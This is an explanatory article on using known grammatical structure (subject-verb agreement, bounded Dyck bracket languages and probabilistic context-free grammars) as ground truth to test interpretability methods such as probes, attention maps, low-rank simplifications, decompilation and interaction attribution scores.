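# Using known grammatical structure as ground truth to validate interpretability methods

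## What grammar tells us independently of the model, and what it does not

Interpretability research studies what a neural network represents internally and how it produces its output. Much of its test material has come from language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of how a small network's internal states changed as it processed a sentence word by word. It also describes a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that tried to read properties such as syntactic category from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

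An interpretability method takes a network and returns an explanation, such as that a neuron responds to plural nouns or that a group of components selects the verb. The network's inner workings come from training rather than design, so there is seldom a known design to check the explanation against. Grammar helps by providing facts about the sentence that we know without examining the network. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" is plural and the verb agrees with it, regardless of how a network processes the sentence.

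The need for such a check is well documented. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, divides the work of explaining a network into three steps: break it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. It says that researchers have too often treated the proposal as the conclusion, and that faithful explanations are hard to tell from merely plausible ones. In one case it cites, people inspected the passages that most strongly activated a direction inside BERT, an early language model from Google, and assigned the direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the passages came from. In another, some methods for scoring the importance of each part of an input gave scores that did not depend on the model.

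Researchers can test an explanation without ground truth by using it to predict what happens when they switch off a component, or by checking whether a different method leads to the same description. But two methods can share an error, and a false explanation can yield a correct prediction. Sharkey and colleagues therefore also call for benchmarks that compare interpretations with explanations known to be true.

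### The grammar, in one sentence

The example about the keys comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), an influential early test of grammar in neural networks. Grammarians sort words into parts of speech according to how they behave in sentences. "Keys" and "cabinet" are nouns, "are" is a verb, and "to" is a preposition. English nouns have number, which is either singular or plural. A present-tense verb takes a form that matches the number of its subject ("the key is", "the keys are"), which is called subject-verb agreement.

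The subject of the example is the whole phrase "the keys to the cabinet", but only its head noun, "keys", determines the verb's form. A noun like "cabinet", which is closer to the verb but doesn't affect its form, is a distractor. When its number differs from the subject's, as it does here, linguists also call it an attractor, because people occasionally make the verb agree with it and say "the keys to the cabinet is".

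A dependency tree represents this structure as labelled links between words. One link, labelled as subject, connects "keys" directly to the verb, while "cabinet" attaches lower down, inside the phrase that modifies "keys". The subject and verb are adjacent in the tree no matter how many words separate them in the sentence. Because that number has no upper limit, a rule that checks only a fixed number of preceding words cannot get agreement right in general.

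A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical property, such as "the key is" and "the keys are". Tests of behaviour often pair a correct sentence with an incorrect one. For example, an experimenter gives a language model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". As Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*, most researchers prefer this to asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical, because answering that well also requires knowing what "grammatical" means. Minimal pairs are plentiful, and BLiMP, a widely used English benchmark, has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 types.

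### The parts of a network

A language model predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one; GPT-3, for instance, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the update at layer k in two steps, with H standing for the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens together:

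H′ₖ = Hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(Hₖ₋₁)

Hₖ = H′ₖ + MLPₖ(H′ₖ)

The first step is attention. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens before it and adds in a weighted mixture of their information. The second step is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. When people talk about neurons in a model, they usually mean the MLP's units. Only attention moves information between tokens. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the next token at the position of "cabinet", so the plural of "keys" can affect that prediction only if one or more attention heads have moved that information there.

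Four tools come up again and again in this literature:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, say singular or plural, from the network's activations.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few units, called latents, out of a large stock. The motive is that single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the illustration of one neuron that fires both for plural nouns and for comments in Python code. The hope is that a latent will stand for one thing only.
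- An intervention changes an activation while the network is running. An experimenter can process "The keys to the cabinet", swap in an activation recorded from "The key to the cabinet", and see whether the preferred verb flips from "are" to "is".
- A circuit is a small set of components, such as heads and neurons, that researchers credit with carrying out a given behaviour.

### Three kinds of ground truth

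Label truth is an independently known fact about a sentence, such as that its subject is plural or that its third word is a preposition. It comes from linguists' annotations or from the way an experimenter constructed the sentence, and it can take very little work to collect. Linzen and colleagues extracted about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia by finding present-tense verbs and noting each verb's form, so they did not have to identify the subject. They did need a parser, a program that assigns the tree automatically, to find which sentences contained attractors, and parsers make mistakes. Speakers also differ on what is grammatical; many British speakers accept "the committee are". But for the plain cases that most experiments use, the labels are about as certain as facts about language can be.

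Grammatical labels let us check a claim such as "this latent is active on plural nouns", but not whether the network uses the latent. In "The keys to the cabinet", the labels "plural" for "keys" and "singular" for "cabinet" are equally valid, and a probe might well recover both from the activations at the end of the phrase, yet only the number of "keys" should decide the verb. Sharkey and colleagues note more generally that probes detect correlations, so they can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. They recommend using probes only as a source of hypotheses.

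Generator truth is full knowledge of the rules that produced the training data. It exists only for artificial languages, where an experimenter writes a grammar and a program generates sentences from it. The experimenter then knows the exact tree for every sentence and, if the rules have probabilities, can also calculate how likely each continuation was. Knowing the rules still doesn't tell us what the network learned from the data.

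Mechanism truth is knowledge of the algorithm the network runs. Any claim about a circuit is a claim about this algorithm, for example that certain heads find the subject and certain neurons pass its number on to the verb. Grammar describes the sentences and, for artificial languages, their source, but it does not describe the network.

### Correct agreement by the wrong rule

A network that continues "The keys to the cabinets" with "are" may have located the subject and matched its number, or it may have copied the number of the nearest noun without representing a subject at all. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, call these rules AGREE-SUBJECT and AGREE-RECENT. The two rules give the same verb whenever the subject and the nearest noun have the same number.

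| Beginning of the sentence | Verb if it agrees with the subject | Verb if it agrees with the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are |

McCoy and colleagues trained networks to put past-tense sentences into the present, using only sentences where the two rules coincide. They then tested them on sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam", where the subject rule gives "swims" and the nearest-noun rule gives "swim". Several recurrent networks, the type that dominated before transformers, reached a median of 100% on ordinary test sentences and 0% on the conflicting ones. A network whose structure followed the correct parse tree of each sentence scored 94% on the conflicting sentences and 96% on the ordinary ones, where it did slightly worse than the networks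 with the wrong rule.

Transformers can learn either rule. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on the same kind of task with 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Every run had perfect accuracy on ordinary test sentences. Accuracy on conflicting sentences depended on how many of the training sentences had a clause between subject and verb, like "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here". When these made up only 5% of the data, most runs scored below chance on conflicting sentences of the simpler type, "The keys to the cabinet are here".

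The clearest result comes from a related task, turning statements into questions, and Qin and colleagues report a matching pattern for agreement. Every run that settled on a stable behaviour ended at either 100% or 0% on sentences where the rules conflict. With some mixtures of training data, both outcomes occurred in networks that differed only in their random seed. The remaining runs kept switching back and forth between the rules during training.

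Qin and colleagues knew exactly how every sentence in these experiments was generated, because all of them came from a context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules that builds each sentence together with its tree. Even so, many of the trained networks did not compute agreement over trees, so the grammar alone could not establish that a network did. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same design to newer architectures, with 100,000 ambiguous training examples per task and a separate set of 10,000 that only the tree-based rule gets right.

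Natural text is almost as bad at separating the shortcut from the grammatical rule as a deliberately ambiguous training set. Linzen and colleagues trained one version of their network only on the nouns before the verb, in order, and it chose the wrong number only about 4% of the time. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, its error rate rose to between 40% and 46%, compared with roughly 6% for the network that saw every word. A method tested on randomly chosen sentences is therefore tested mostly on cases where the shortcut and the rule predict the same verb number.

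There is little doubt that current models get agreement right. Millière reports that even BERT was close to perfect on these tests, with no noticeable decline when several attractors intervened. This rules out the nearest-noun rule as the full explanation, but not every shortcut. "Agree with the first noun" also produces "The keys to the cabinet are", and fails only on sentences with a different structure, such as "According to the guards, the key is missing". A model might also have memorized which words tend to go together. To test for this, one control that Millière describes replaces every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form, which leaves the sentence grammatical but meaningless. Recurrent networks lost only a little accuracy, and BERT did better still. Each control rules out only particular alternatives, and there are always other possible ones. *Understanding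 or Memorizing?* (2026), a case study of German articles, notes that scores on minimal-pair benchmarks leave open whether abstract rules, surface heuristics or memorized patterns explain them.

Even a network that follows the subject rule on every sentence could do so in more than one way. When predicting the verb, an attention head might attend directly to "keys" and retrieve its number. Or earlier heads might copy the subject's number onto each following word, "to", "the", "cabinet", so that the prediction needs only information already at the current position. The outputs and grammatical labels would be the same in both cases, so we have to look inside the network to tell them apart. Intervening on "to" could do this, but interventions do not always settle the matter. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different circuits reproduced the same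 behaviour, and several algorithms passed the same causal tests on one network.

### Networks built from a known program

A network's true mechanism is known if one starts from an algorithm and builds the network to fit it. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) present a compiler that converts a short program, such as one that checks whether brackets balance, into the weights of a transformer, so anyone can look up what each component does. But these networks are unrealistic. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that no two properties share the same directions in the activations, whereas researchers believe properties do share directions in ordinary trained networks. *InterpBench* narrows the gap with 86 transformers trained to match prescribed circuits under intervention.

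Making a compiled network more realistic can easily remove its exact ground truth. When Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting program into fewer dimensions, it still sorted almost perfectly but encoded the target positions differently from the original. They advise treating a test on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

### Rules known to be false

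Networks trained on language have no known program to check an interpretation against, but we can use grammar to identify claims about them that are certainly false. In English, the gender of a subject never determines whether its verb is singular. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both take "is". If a method finds a variable in a competent English model through which the subject's gender determines the verb's number, that finding is a false positive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to test a method based on interventions.

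False rules avoid part of the difficulty with mechanism. Correct behaviour is compatible with many algorithms, so it cannot confirm any one of them, but it can rule out an algorithm that would have produced different behaviour. A model that prefers "is" after both "the man" and "the woman" is not choosing its verb by gender, and we can say so without knowing how it does choose. However, a model may follow a rule that is false of English. "The verb agrees with the nearest noun" is false of English, but it correctly described many of the networks that Qin and colleagues trained. A false rule is therefore a fair test only once we have checked the model's output and found that the model does not follow the rule.

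## Bracket languages: when attention patterns and simplified models mislead

Bracket languages are among the simplest artificial languages with nested structure like that of sentences. Two studies have used them to test common ways of explaining a transformer: reading its attention maps, and replacing part of it with a simpler version that is easier to describe. Each method could mislead researchers about a network even though the task was fully known.

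### What a bracket predictor has to track

A Dyck language is the set of all strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and the pairs nest properly. With round and curly brackets, `{()}` is in the language and `({)}` is not. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A bounded-depth Dyck language, Dyck-(k, D), has k types of bracket and excludes every string whose depth exceeds D. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, point out that this limit matters little for imitating natural language, where recursion rarely goes more than a few levels deep.

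The standard way to parse such a string uses a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. Each opening bracket goes onto the end of the list, and each closing bracket removes the last one. For the unfinished string `{((){}`, the process runs as follows:

| Bracket just read | Depth | Unmatched opening brackets | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{` | 1 | `{` | `}` |
| `(` | 2 | `{(` | `)` |
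| `(` | 3 | `{((` | `)` |
| `)` | 2 | `{(` | `)` |
| `{` | 3 | `{({` | `}` |
| `}` | 2 | `{(` | `)` |

After the sixth bracket, the only closing bracket allowed is `)`, because the last unmatched opening bracket is the `(` in second place. The most recent opening bracket, a `{`, is already matched, so it is a distractor, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet". To predict correctly, a network needs the type of the last unmatched opening bracket. It also needs the depth, since the next bracket must be an opening one at depth 0 and a closing one at depth D.

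A transformer has no stack, but it can look back over the whole string at every step. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an algorithm that Yao and colleagues designed in 2021 to match brackets this way. In the first layer, an attention head attends evenly to the string, counting opening brackets as positive and closing brackets as negative. This gives the depth divided by the number of brackets read, and the first MLP turns the result into a separate direction for each depth. In the second layer, the attention head finds the most recent opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth, which is always the last unmatched one.

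An attention map shows how much weight each position gives to each earlier one. If a network ran this algorithm, each row of its second-layer map would have nearly all its weight on the last unmatched bracket. Wen and colleagues call such a map stack-like. In 2020, Ebrahimi and colleagues had reported such maps in trained networks, which suggested that attention maps could show how a transformer parses.

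### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues asked which two-layer transformers correctly predict bounded Dyck strings of every length. They assumed that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there, so the second layer has to determine which bracket is still open. This assumption doesn't weaken their conclusion, since a less restricted first layer could only add solutions.

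In the second layer, the last bracket read, q, gives every bracket x in the string a score. The weight of x is proportional to the exponential of its score, and x contributes this weight multiplied by a vector, its value. A network meets the balance condition if, for every matching pair of brackets,

score(open, q) − score(close, q) is the same for every closing bracket q that leaves a bracket open.

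Their theorem is that, under some technical assumptions, a network of this kind can be optimal at every length only if it meets the condition. Conversely, they construct optimal networks for which meeting the condition is enough. The argument that the condition is necessary resembles the pumping lemma, a classic tool of formal language theory that works by repeating part of a string:

1. Take an unfinished string that ends in a closing bracket and still has a bracket open. Insert a matched pair such as `()` into it β times. The correct prediction stays the same, because completed pairs have no bearing on what may come next.
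2. Let v be the sum of all contributions before the insertion, and S the joint contribution of one inserted pair. The new sum is v + βS, which the network then rescales to a fixed length.
3. Suppose S is not zero. As β grows, βS swamps v, and the rescaled sum points more and more nearly along S, whatever v was.
4. Only v carries the type of the last unmatched bracket. Two strings that differ in that bracket need different predictions, but with enough inserted pairs the network gives them almost the same one. A network that is right at every length must therefore have S = 0, so the two brackets of a pair cancel.

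The cancellation has to work for every q. Since the values don't depend on q, the balance condition requires the ratio between the two weights to be independent of q too.

The condition restricts the difference between two scores but leaves the scores themselves largely free, so the last unmatched bracket needn't have a high score. A network could even give every bracket the same score, which makes every difference zero. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers can generate Dyck strings of arbitrary length.

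The example `{((){}` shows how the network can parse a string correctly even though every row of its attention map is flat. The first layer finds the depth by averaging, with a start symbol as a fixed reference, because without one the averages over `(` and `((` would be identical. In the second layer, each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction, with opening brackets positive and closing brackets negative. When the network adds the vectors for all six brackets, the pairs `()` and `{}` cancel, leaving a `{` at depth 1 and a `(` at depth 2. The last bracket's vector gives the current depth, 2, and the MLP looks up the type that remains at that depth.

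Real training stops short of the optimum and uses strings of limited length, so the paper also proves an approximate version. When the loss is low enough on strings of length N, the contribution of a matched pair is at most a constant divided by N, relative to the attention output for a short reference string.

The paper also shows that one can, with high probability, approximate any given transformer by setting some weights to zero in a random transformer that is larger and four times as deep. Two networks with quite different functions can therefore share an identical weight matrix, and nobody could tell them apart from that matrix alone. Wen and colleagues use these results to argue against what they call myopic methods, which examine one component at a time. They add that circuit-level understanding of a particular model remains possible.

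### Attention maps in trained networks

These theorems establish that networks with uninformative attention exist, but training might still tend to produce stack-like attention. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one attention head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets from Dyck-(2, 4). All predicted the final closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time. Their attention maps varied with the random seed, learning rate and positional encoding, and most were not stack-like. Networks with attention fixed as uniform reached over 99% accuracy.

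The researchers measured the spread by training each design from 40 random starting points and adding up the squared differences between pairs of attention maps on the same string. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for maps of random weights. So the map of one successful network is little help in predicting the map of another. But the average fell to 0.24 when the researchers imposed a simple first layer of the kind the theorem assumes. Theory allows many maps in that case, but training still settled on similar ones, so the range of possible solutions is a poor guide to how much trained networks will vary.

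On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, the networks' accuracy was far from optimal, and Wen and colleagues infer that the networks had not learned the correct algorithm. Networks with larger violations of the balance condition tended to do worse on these strings. When the researchers added a training penalty for any change in a network's predictions after matched brackets were added to the start of the string, violations fell and accuracy on long strings rose. The size of the violation depends on scores and values together, so it can't be read off an attention map, but it is interpretable and helps predict behaviour on new strings.

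Attention can also look meaningful when it isn't. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues describe transformers trained to copy bracket strings. In a four-layer network with over 96% accuracy, one layer attended to closing brackets and another to particular bracket types. An observer could easily mistake these heads for parts of a parser. But copying requires no information from other positions, because the residual stream can carry each bracket straight to the output. Another network of the same kind had some heads like these and others that attended to the current position, which does solve the task. The attention maps alone were not enough to distinguish the useful heads from the irrelevant ones. The paper calls this evidence preliminary and allows that interpretable attention patterns may emerge, though perhaps infrequently.

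### Simplified copies that fail on new strings

The networks that Friedman and colleagues trained did have stack-like attention. The training data was 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10), which has 20 types of bracket and depths up to 10. In the two-layer networks, the second-layer head gave the most weight to the last unmatched opening bracket. These networks may have differed from Wen and colleagues' because they had too few dimensions for the cancelling construction, though neither study tested this. The construction gives each combination of type and depth its own direction, which takes 8 directions for Dyck-(2, 4) and 200 for Dyck-(20, 10). Friedman and colleagues' networks had only 32 dimensions.

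An attention head computes its scores by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. Researchers who want to explain a head often simplify these vectors first, then describe the simplified version. Friedman and colleagues tested three simplifications of the second-layer head:

- Low-rank projection uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions along which the keys and queries vary most, and discards the rest.
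- Clustering sorts the vectors into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention puts all the weight on the single bracket with the highest score.

They fitted the projections and the clusters to 1,000 training strings, whereas one-hot attention needs no data. They then put each simplified head back into the network and compared the network's predictions with those of the original.

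The familiar test strings had the same sequences of opening and closing brackets as strings in the training set, but with different bracket types. A second set had new sequences within the training depth, and a third nested more deeply than the training data. All scores are for closing brackets at least ten positions from their matching opening brackets. The original networks' accuracy was perfect on the familiar strings, nearly perfect on the new sequences and about 75% on the deeper ones.

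On the familiar strings, projecting the keys and queries onto as few as four dimensions left nearly 100% of predictions unchanged, so those dimensions seemed to explain the head. On new strings, the original network still got almost everything right, but the simplified one's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The new strings were much longer on average, but the gap appeared even on those of at most 32 tokens. On the deeper set, a version with eight dimensions did poorly in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded. Clustering produced similar gaps.

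One-hot attention matched the original network closely except on the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone relying on it would therefore overestimate how well the network generalizes, rather than underestimate it as they would with the low-rank version.

Friedman and colleagues traced much of the low-rank error to a regularity of the language. An even number of brackets always lies between a bracket and its partner, so whether a depth is odd or even rules out half the candidates. This distinction was prominent in the keys and queries, and the simplified head kept it. When the head made a mistake, it usually attended to a bracket an even number of positions from the right one. It had lost finer differences between depths, which accounted for less of the variation in the vectors but mattered on new strings. They acknowledge that fitting the simplification to a wider range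 of strings might help. However, a method that keeps whatever varies most can still drop a difference that varies little but that the network needs.

The same test on models of computer code gave a milder result. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java functions, then projected the keys and queries of one head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. Agreement was not discernibly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because other features of human-written code also help to predict the bracket. The gaps between languages were larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function. For repeated words, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. That head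 seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

The two studies show that an explanation can fit all the data used to find it and still misdescribe the network. Wen and colleagues' networks gave the same answers with different attention patterns, while Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks matched the originals only on familiar strings. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about circuits, which can match the model's output exactly on a single input and yet compute a vastly different function. Because the grammar of a bracket language is known, an experimenter can generate more inputs with known answers and find where the explanation and the network diverge.

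### Recovering the algorithm from the whole network

Theoretical work since then has confirmed that a transformer can handle brackets without imitating a stack. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a two-layer construction for a single bracket type. The first layer uses uniform attention to compute a running balance of opening and closing brackets, and the second adds up any errors, such as a closing bracket that appears before any opening one. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) proves that counting is enough for any fixed number of bracket types if depth is limited. Its program counts opening and closing brackets separately for each type at each depth. The problem is harder without a depth limit, so results about bounded languages need not carry over.

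A trained network may do something else. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find out by analyzing the whole network. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Their method does the reverse of the compiler Tracr, recovering a RASP program from a normally trained network. They first translate the network into an equivalent but enormous program. This step requires that a linear operation can replace each of the network's normalization steps. They then delete everything that makes little difference to the output and try to replace what remains with simple operations. They count the result as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program's predictions match the network's at every position scored during training.

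For a network trained on one type of bracket with a maximum depth of 4, this produced a four-line program. Uniform attention counts the opening and closing brackets. The program allows another opening bracket if the difference is below 4, a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing ones, and the end of the string if the counts are equal. The network's attention map would reveal almost nothing about this simple rule, but Huang and colleagues recovered it. They trained the network on strings shorter than 50, and the program still matched it on strings of up to 150. This gives some protection against the kind of failure Friedman and colleagues found.

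The result limits how far the pessimism of Wen and colleagues' paper applies, but it doesn't contradict the paper's theorem, because decompilation isn't a myopic method. The case is also easier, since with one type of bracket the network only needs to track depth, not which type is open. Even so, the programs for depths 2 and 12 were more complicated, and the method failed at depth 3 because the linear replacement didn't work. Across all the formal languages, Huang and colleagues recovered programs for 9 of the 14 on which networks generalized to longer strings, and for none of the 3 on which networks didn't. A failure is hard to interpret, because the network may have no short program or the method may have missed it.

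Attention maps can still be a good place to start. A Dyck path is a bracket string with one type of bracket, drawn as a path of upward and sideways steps. Mathematicians study a rearrangement of these paths called the zeta map. *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to compute it. Attention from the output to the input was the most informative signal inside the network. It began at the highest points of the path, often moved on through neighbouring steps, and ignored upward steps throughout. In an earlier version of the work, *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025), besides examining the attention maps, the researchers removed all attention to the upward steps and used probes to confirm that the network computed the height of the path at each point. The result was an explicit algorithm that one can check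 without reference to the network.

### Brackets in pretrained language models

Small networks trained only on brackets may have little in common with large language models. Wen and colleagues answer this objection for their theorem by pointing out that a larger network can contain the small one, with extra layers that pass their input along unchanged, so enlarging a network can only add solutions. Uninformative attention therefore remains possible in large models, but this doesn't show that it is common. They acknowledge that researchers have often found heads with interpretable attention in models trained on natural text.

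In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven pretrained models close brackets in Python code. The models ranged from 124 million parameters (GPT-2 Small) to about 7 billion, all small by current standards. The prompts contained nested function calls such as `print(str(str(123`, and the model had to produce the right number of closing brackets, from one to four, as a single token. Every model was perfect with one or two brackets, but all the GPT-2 models scored 0% with four.

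For each attention head and MLP neuron, the researchers checked which of the four tokens its output favoured. They found no single bracket-closing mechanism. In CodeLlama-7b, 27 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate on exactly one of the four cases, 6 on two cases, and only one on all four. That head was almost 100% accurate, better than the complete model's 96%. Although it can accurately be described as closing brackets, it explains the model poorly, because the model's output also depends on many less reliable components. The head's attention doesn't explain its accuracy either, because it attended mainly to the first function name, which is the same in every prompt and so can't by itself distinguish two missing brackets from four.

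Rai and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the reliable heads can drive the output. When they amplified ten of them in GPT-2 XL, accuracy on three and four brackets rose from 0% to about 100%. In Pythia-6.9b, either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads could raise accuracy on four brackets to about 100%, so a successful intervention on one set didn't show that the model depended on that set alone. The prompts were synthetic, and the analysis assumes that components add their contributions to the output, so it may miss heads that suppress others. Within those limits, the pretrained models look less tidy than the small bracket networks, and the results give no reason to trust single-component explanations more in large models.

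The evidence on whether explanations carry over to new inputs is less clear. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports how circuits found in GPT-2 on one kind of prompt performed on others. The task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. With one discovery method, a circuit found on prompts with two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three people. This drop resembles the gap that Friedman and colleagues found, but it may come from the difficulty of the three-person prompts and not from the move to new ones, because a circuit found on the three-person prompts scored even lower on them, at −0.85.

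The evidence about simplified replacements is firmer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* examines interpretable networks that stand in for components of a language model, and uses formal verification to bound how far their outputs can depart from the original's. The bound covers a range of inputs, including ones chosen to make the replacement fail, so it doesn't depend on the choice of test set. The researchers found a substantial gap at every layer, which appeared to grow in later ones. Training the replacements with verification in mind reduced the gap by 90%. They caution that even a faithful replacement can be incomplete, because too narrow a set of features may omit one that matters for safety.

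## Attribution methods and parse-tree probes tested on artificial grammars

Bracket strings share nesting with sentences but little else. Researchers who also want word categories, phrases and realistic word choice generate text from a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), whose rewriting rules have probabilities. They have used PCFGs to test attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and probes meant to read parse trees from a network's activations.

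### A grammar of five rules

In this small grammar, S stands for a sentence, SG for a singular noun phrase and PL for a plural one.

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → SG is here | 0.5 |
| S → PL are here | 0.5 |
| SG → the cabinet | 1 |
| PL → the keys | 0.6 |
| PL → the keys to SG | 0.4 |

To generate a sentence, a program starts with S and keeps replacing categories until only words remain. Where several rules apply, it picks one at random according to their probabilities. One possible derivation is:

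S → PL are here → the keys to SG are here → the keys to the cabinet are here

Multiplying the probabilities of the rules used gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. The only other sentences are "the cabinet is here", with probability 0.5, and "the keys are here", with probability 0.3. "Context-free" means that the options for a category don't depend on the words around it. Subjects and verbs still agree because the grammar has separate categories for singular and plural phrases.

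Besides the tree and the category of every phrase, the grammar gives the exact probability of each next word. After "the keys", "are" has a probability of 60% and "to" has 40%. After "the keys to the cabinet", "are" is certain. Nobody knows these probabilities for natural text, so we can't measure exactly how far a language model's predictions are from the best possible ones.

### Interaction scores on a known rule

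Most attribution methods give each word its own score, which can't show that two words matter only in combination. Interaction methods score pairs or larger groups of words. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested several of these methods on what they call grey-box models. A grey-box model is trained in the ordinary way, rather than built from a known program, but its task leaves little doubt about which parts of the input it must use.

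They trained small recurrent networks to tell well-formed strings from minimally corrupted ones until accuracy reached 100% on training and test data. They assumed the networks had learned the rule, so a faithful method should give high scores to the symbols that the rule connects. Transformers gave similar results.

In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. Suppose a network outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for others. To score a pair of symbols in `aab`, one can replace one or both of them with a stand-in, here `c`:

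| Pair | Both kept | Only the earlier one kept | Only the later one kept | Both replaced | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | `aab`: 1 | `acb`: 0 | `cab`: 0 | `ccb`: 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 |
| Second and third | `aab`: 1 | `aac`: 1 | `acb`: 0 | `acc`: 0 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 |

The score is zero when the effect of one symbol doesn't depend on the other. The Shapley Interaction Index, which comes from game theory, repeats this calculation with every combination of the remaining symbols kept or replaced, and takes a weighted average. The Shapley-Taylor index is a variant of it. Group Ablation only compares the output before and after replacing both symbols. Archipelago instead keeps a group of symbols and replaces everything else. Hessian methods use second derivatives, which measure how the output's sensitivity to one symbol changes with another. Integrated Hessians add up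 these derivatives along a path from a stand-in input to the real one.

Most of these methods need a baseline to replace a removed symbol, which can be a vector of zeros, a fixed substitute, or a symbol sampled from other strings. Jumelet and Zuidema scored each combination of method and baseline by ranking every symbol's interactions and checking how high the correct partner ranked. A score of 1 means the correct partner always ranked first, and random rankings give about 0.5.

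With sampled baselines, several methods were perfect on the identical-symbols language, but not always with the same samples. Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 with samples from well-formed strings and 0.31 with samples from corrupted ones, while Archipelago scored 0.24 and 1.00. The results for strings with two types of bracket were more varied:

| Method | Zero baseline | Each removed bracket replaced by the other type | Replacements sampled to fit the remaining brackets |
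|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | not tested |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | not tested |

The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93 on identical symbols but 0.413 on brackets, worse than chance, so a good result on one grammar did not guarantee a good result on another. The best baseline was also tailored to the bracket grammar, in which switching both brackets of a matching pair from round to square keeps the string well-formed but switching only one breaks it. Jumelet and Zuidema point out that it is unclear what the equivalent would be for English.

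They then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, after training it further to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked how highly each method ranked the interaction between a word and its parent in the dependency tree. The zero baseline, which was mediocre on brackets, gave some of the highest scores, including 0.746 with the Shapley Interaction Index. Group Ablation with replacements sampled jointly from a corpus fell from 0.938 on brackets to 0.491, which is chance level.

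A method that succeeds on a small, controlled task may not work on a large model. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem. But we can't tell from the RoBERTa result which methods failed, because a low score could mean either that the method missed what the model was doing or that the model relied little on links between words and their parents.

### What perfect accuracy establishes

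The grey-box argument assumes that only the grammatical rule can produce perfect accuracy, but the bracket task doesn't guarantee this. Each corrupted string is a well-formed string with one bracket changed. Well-formed strings have equal numbers of `(` and `)`, and of `[` and `]`, so changing any one bracket upsets this balance. A network could therefore score 100% by counting the four symbols and ignoring their order. Such a network would also accept `)(`, but the task never includes strings like that.

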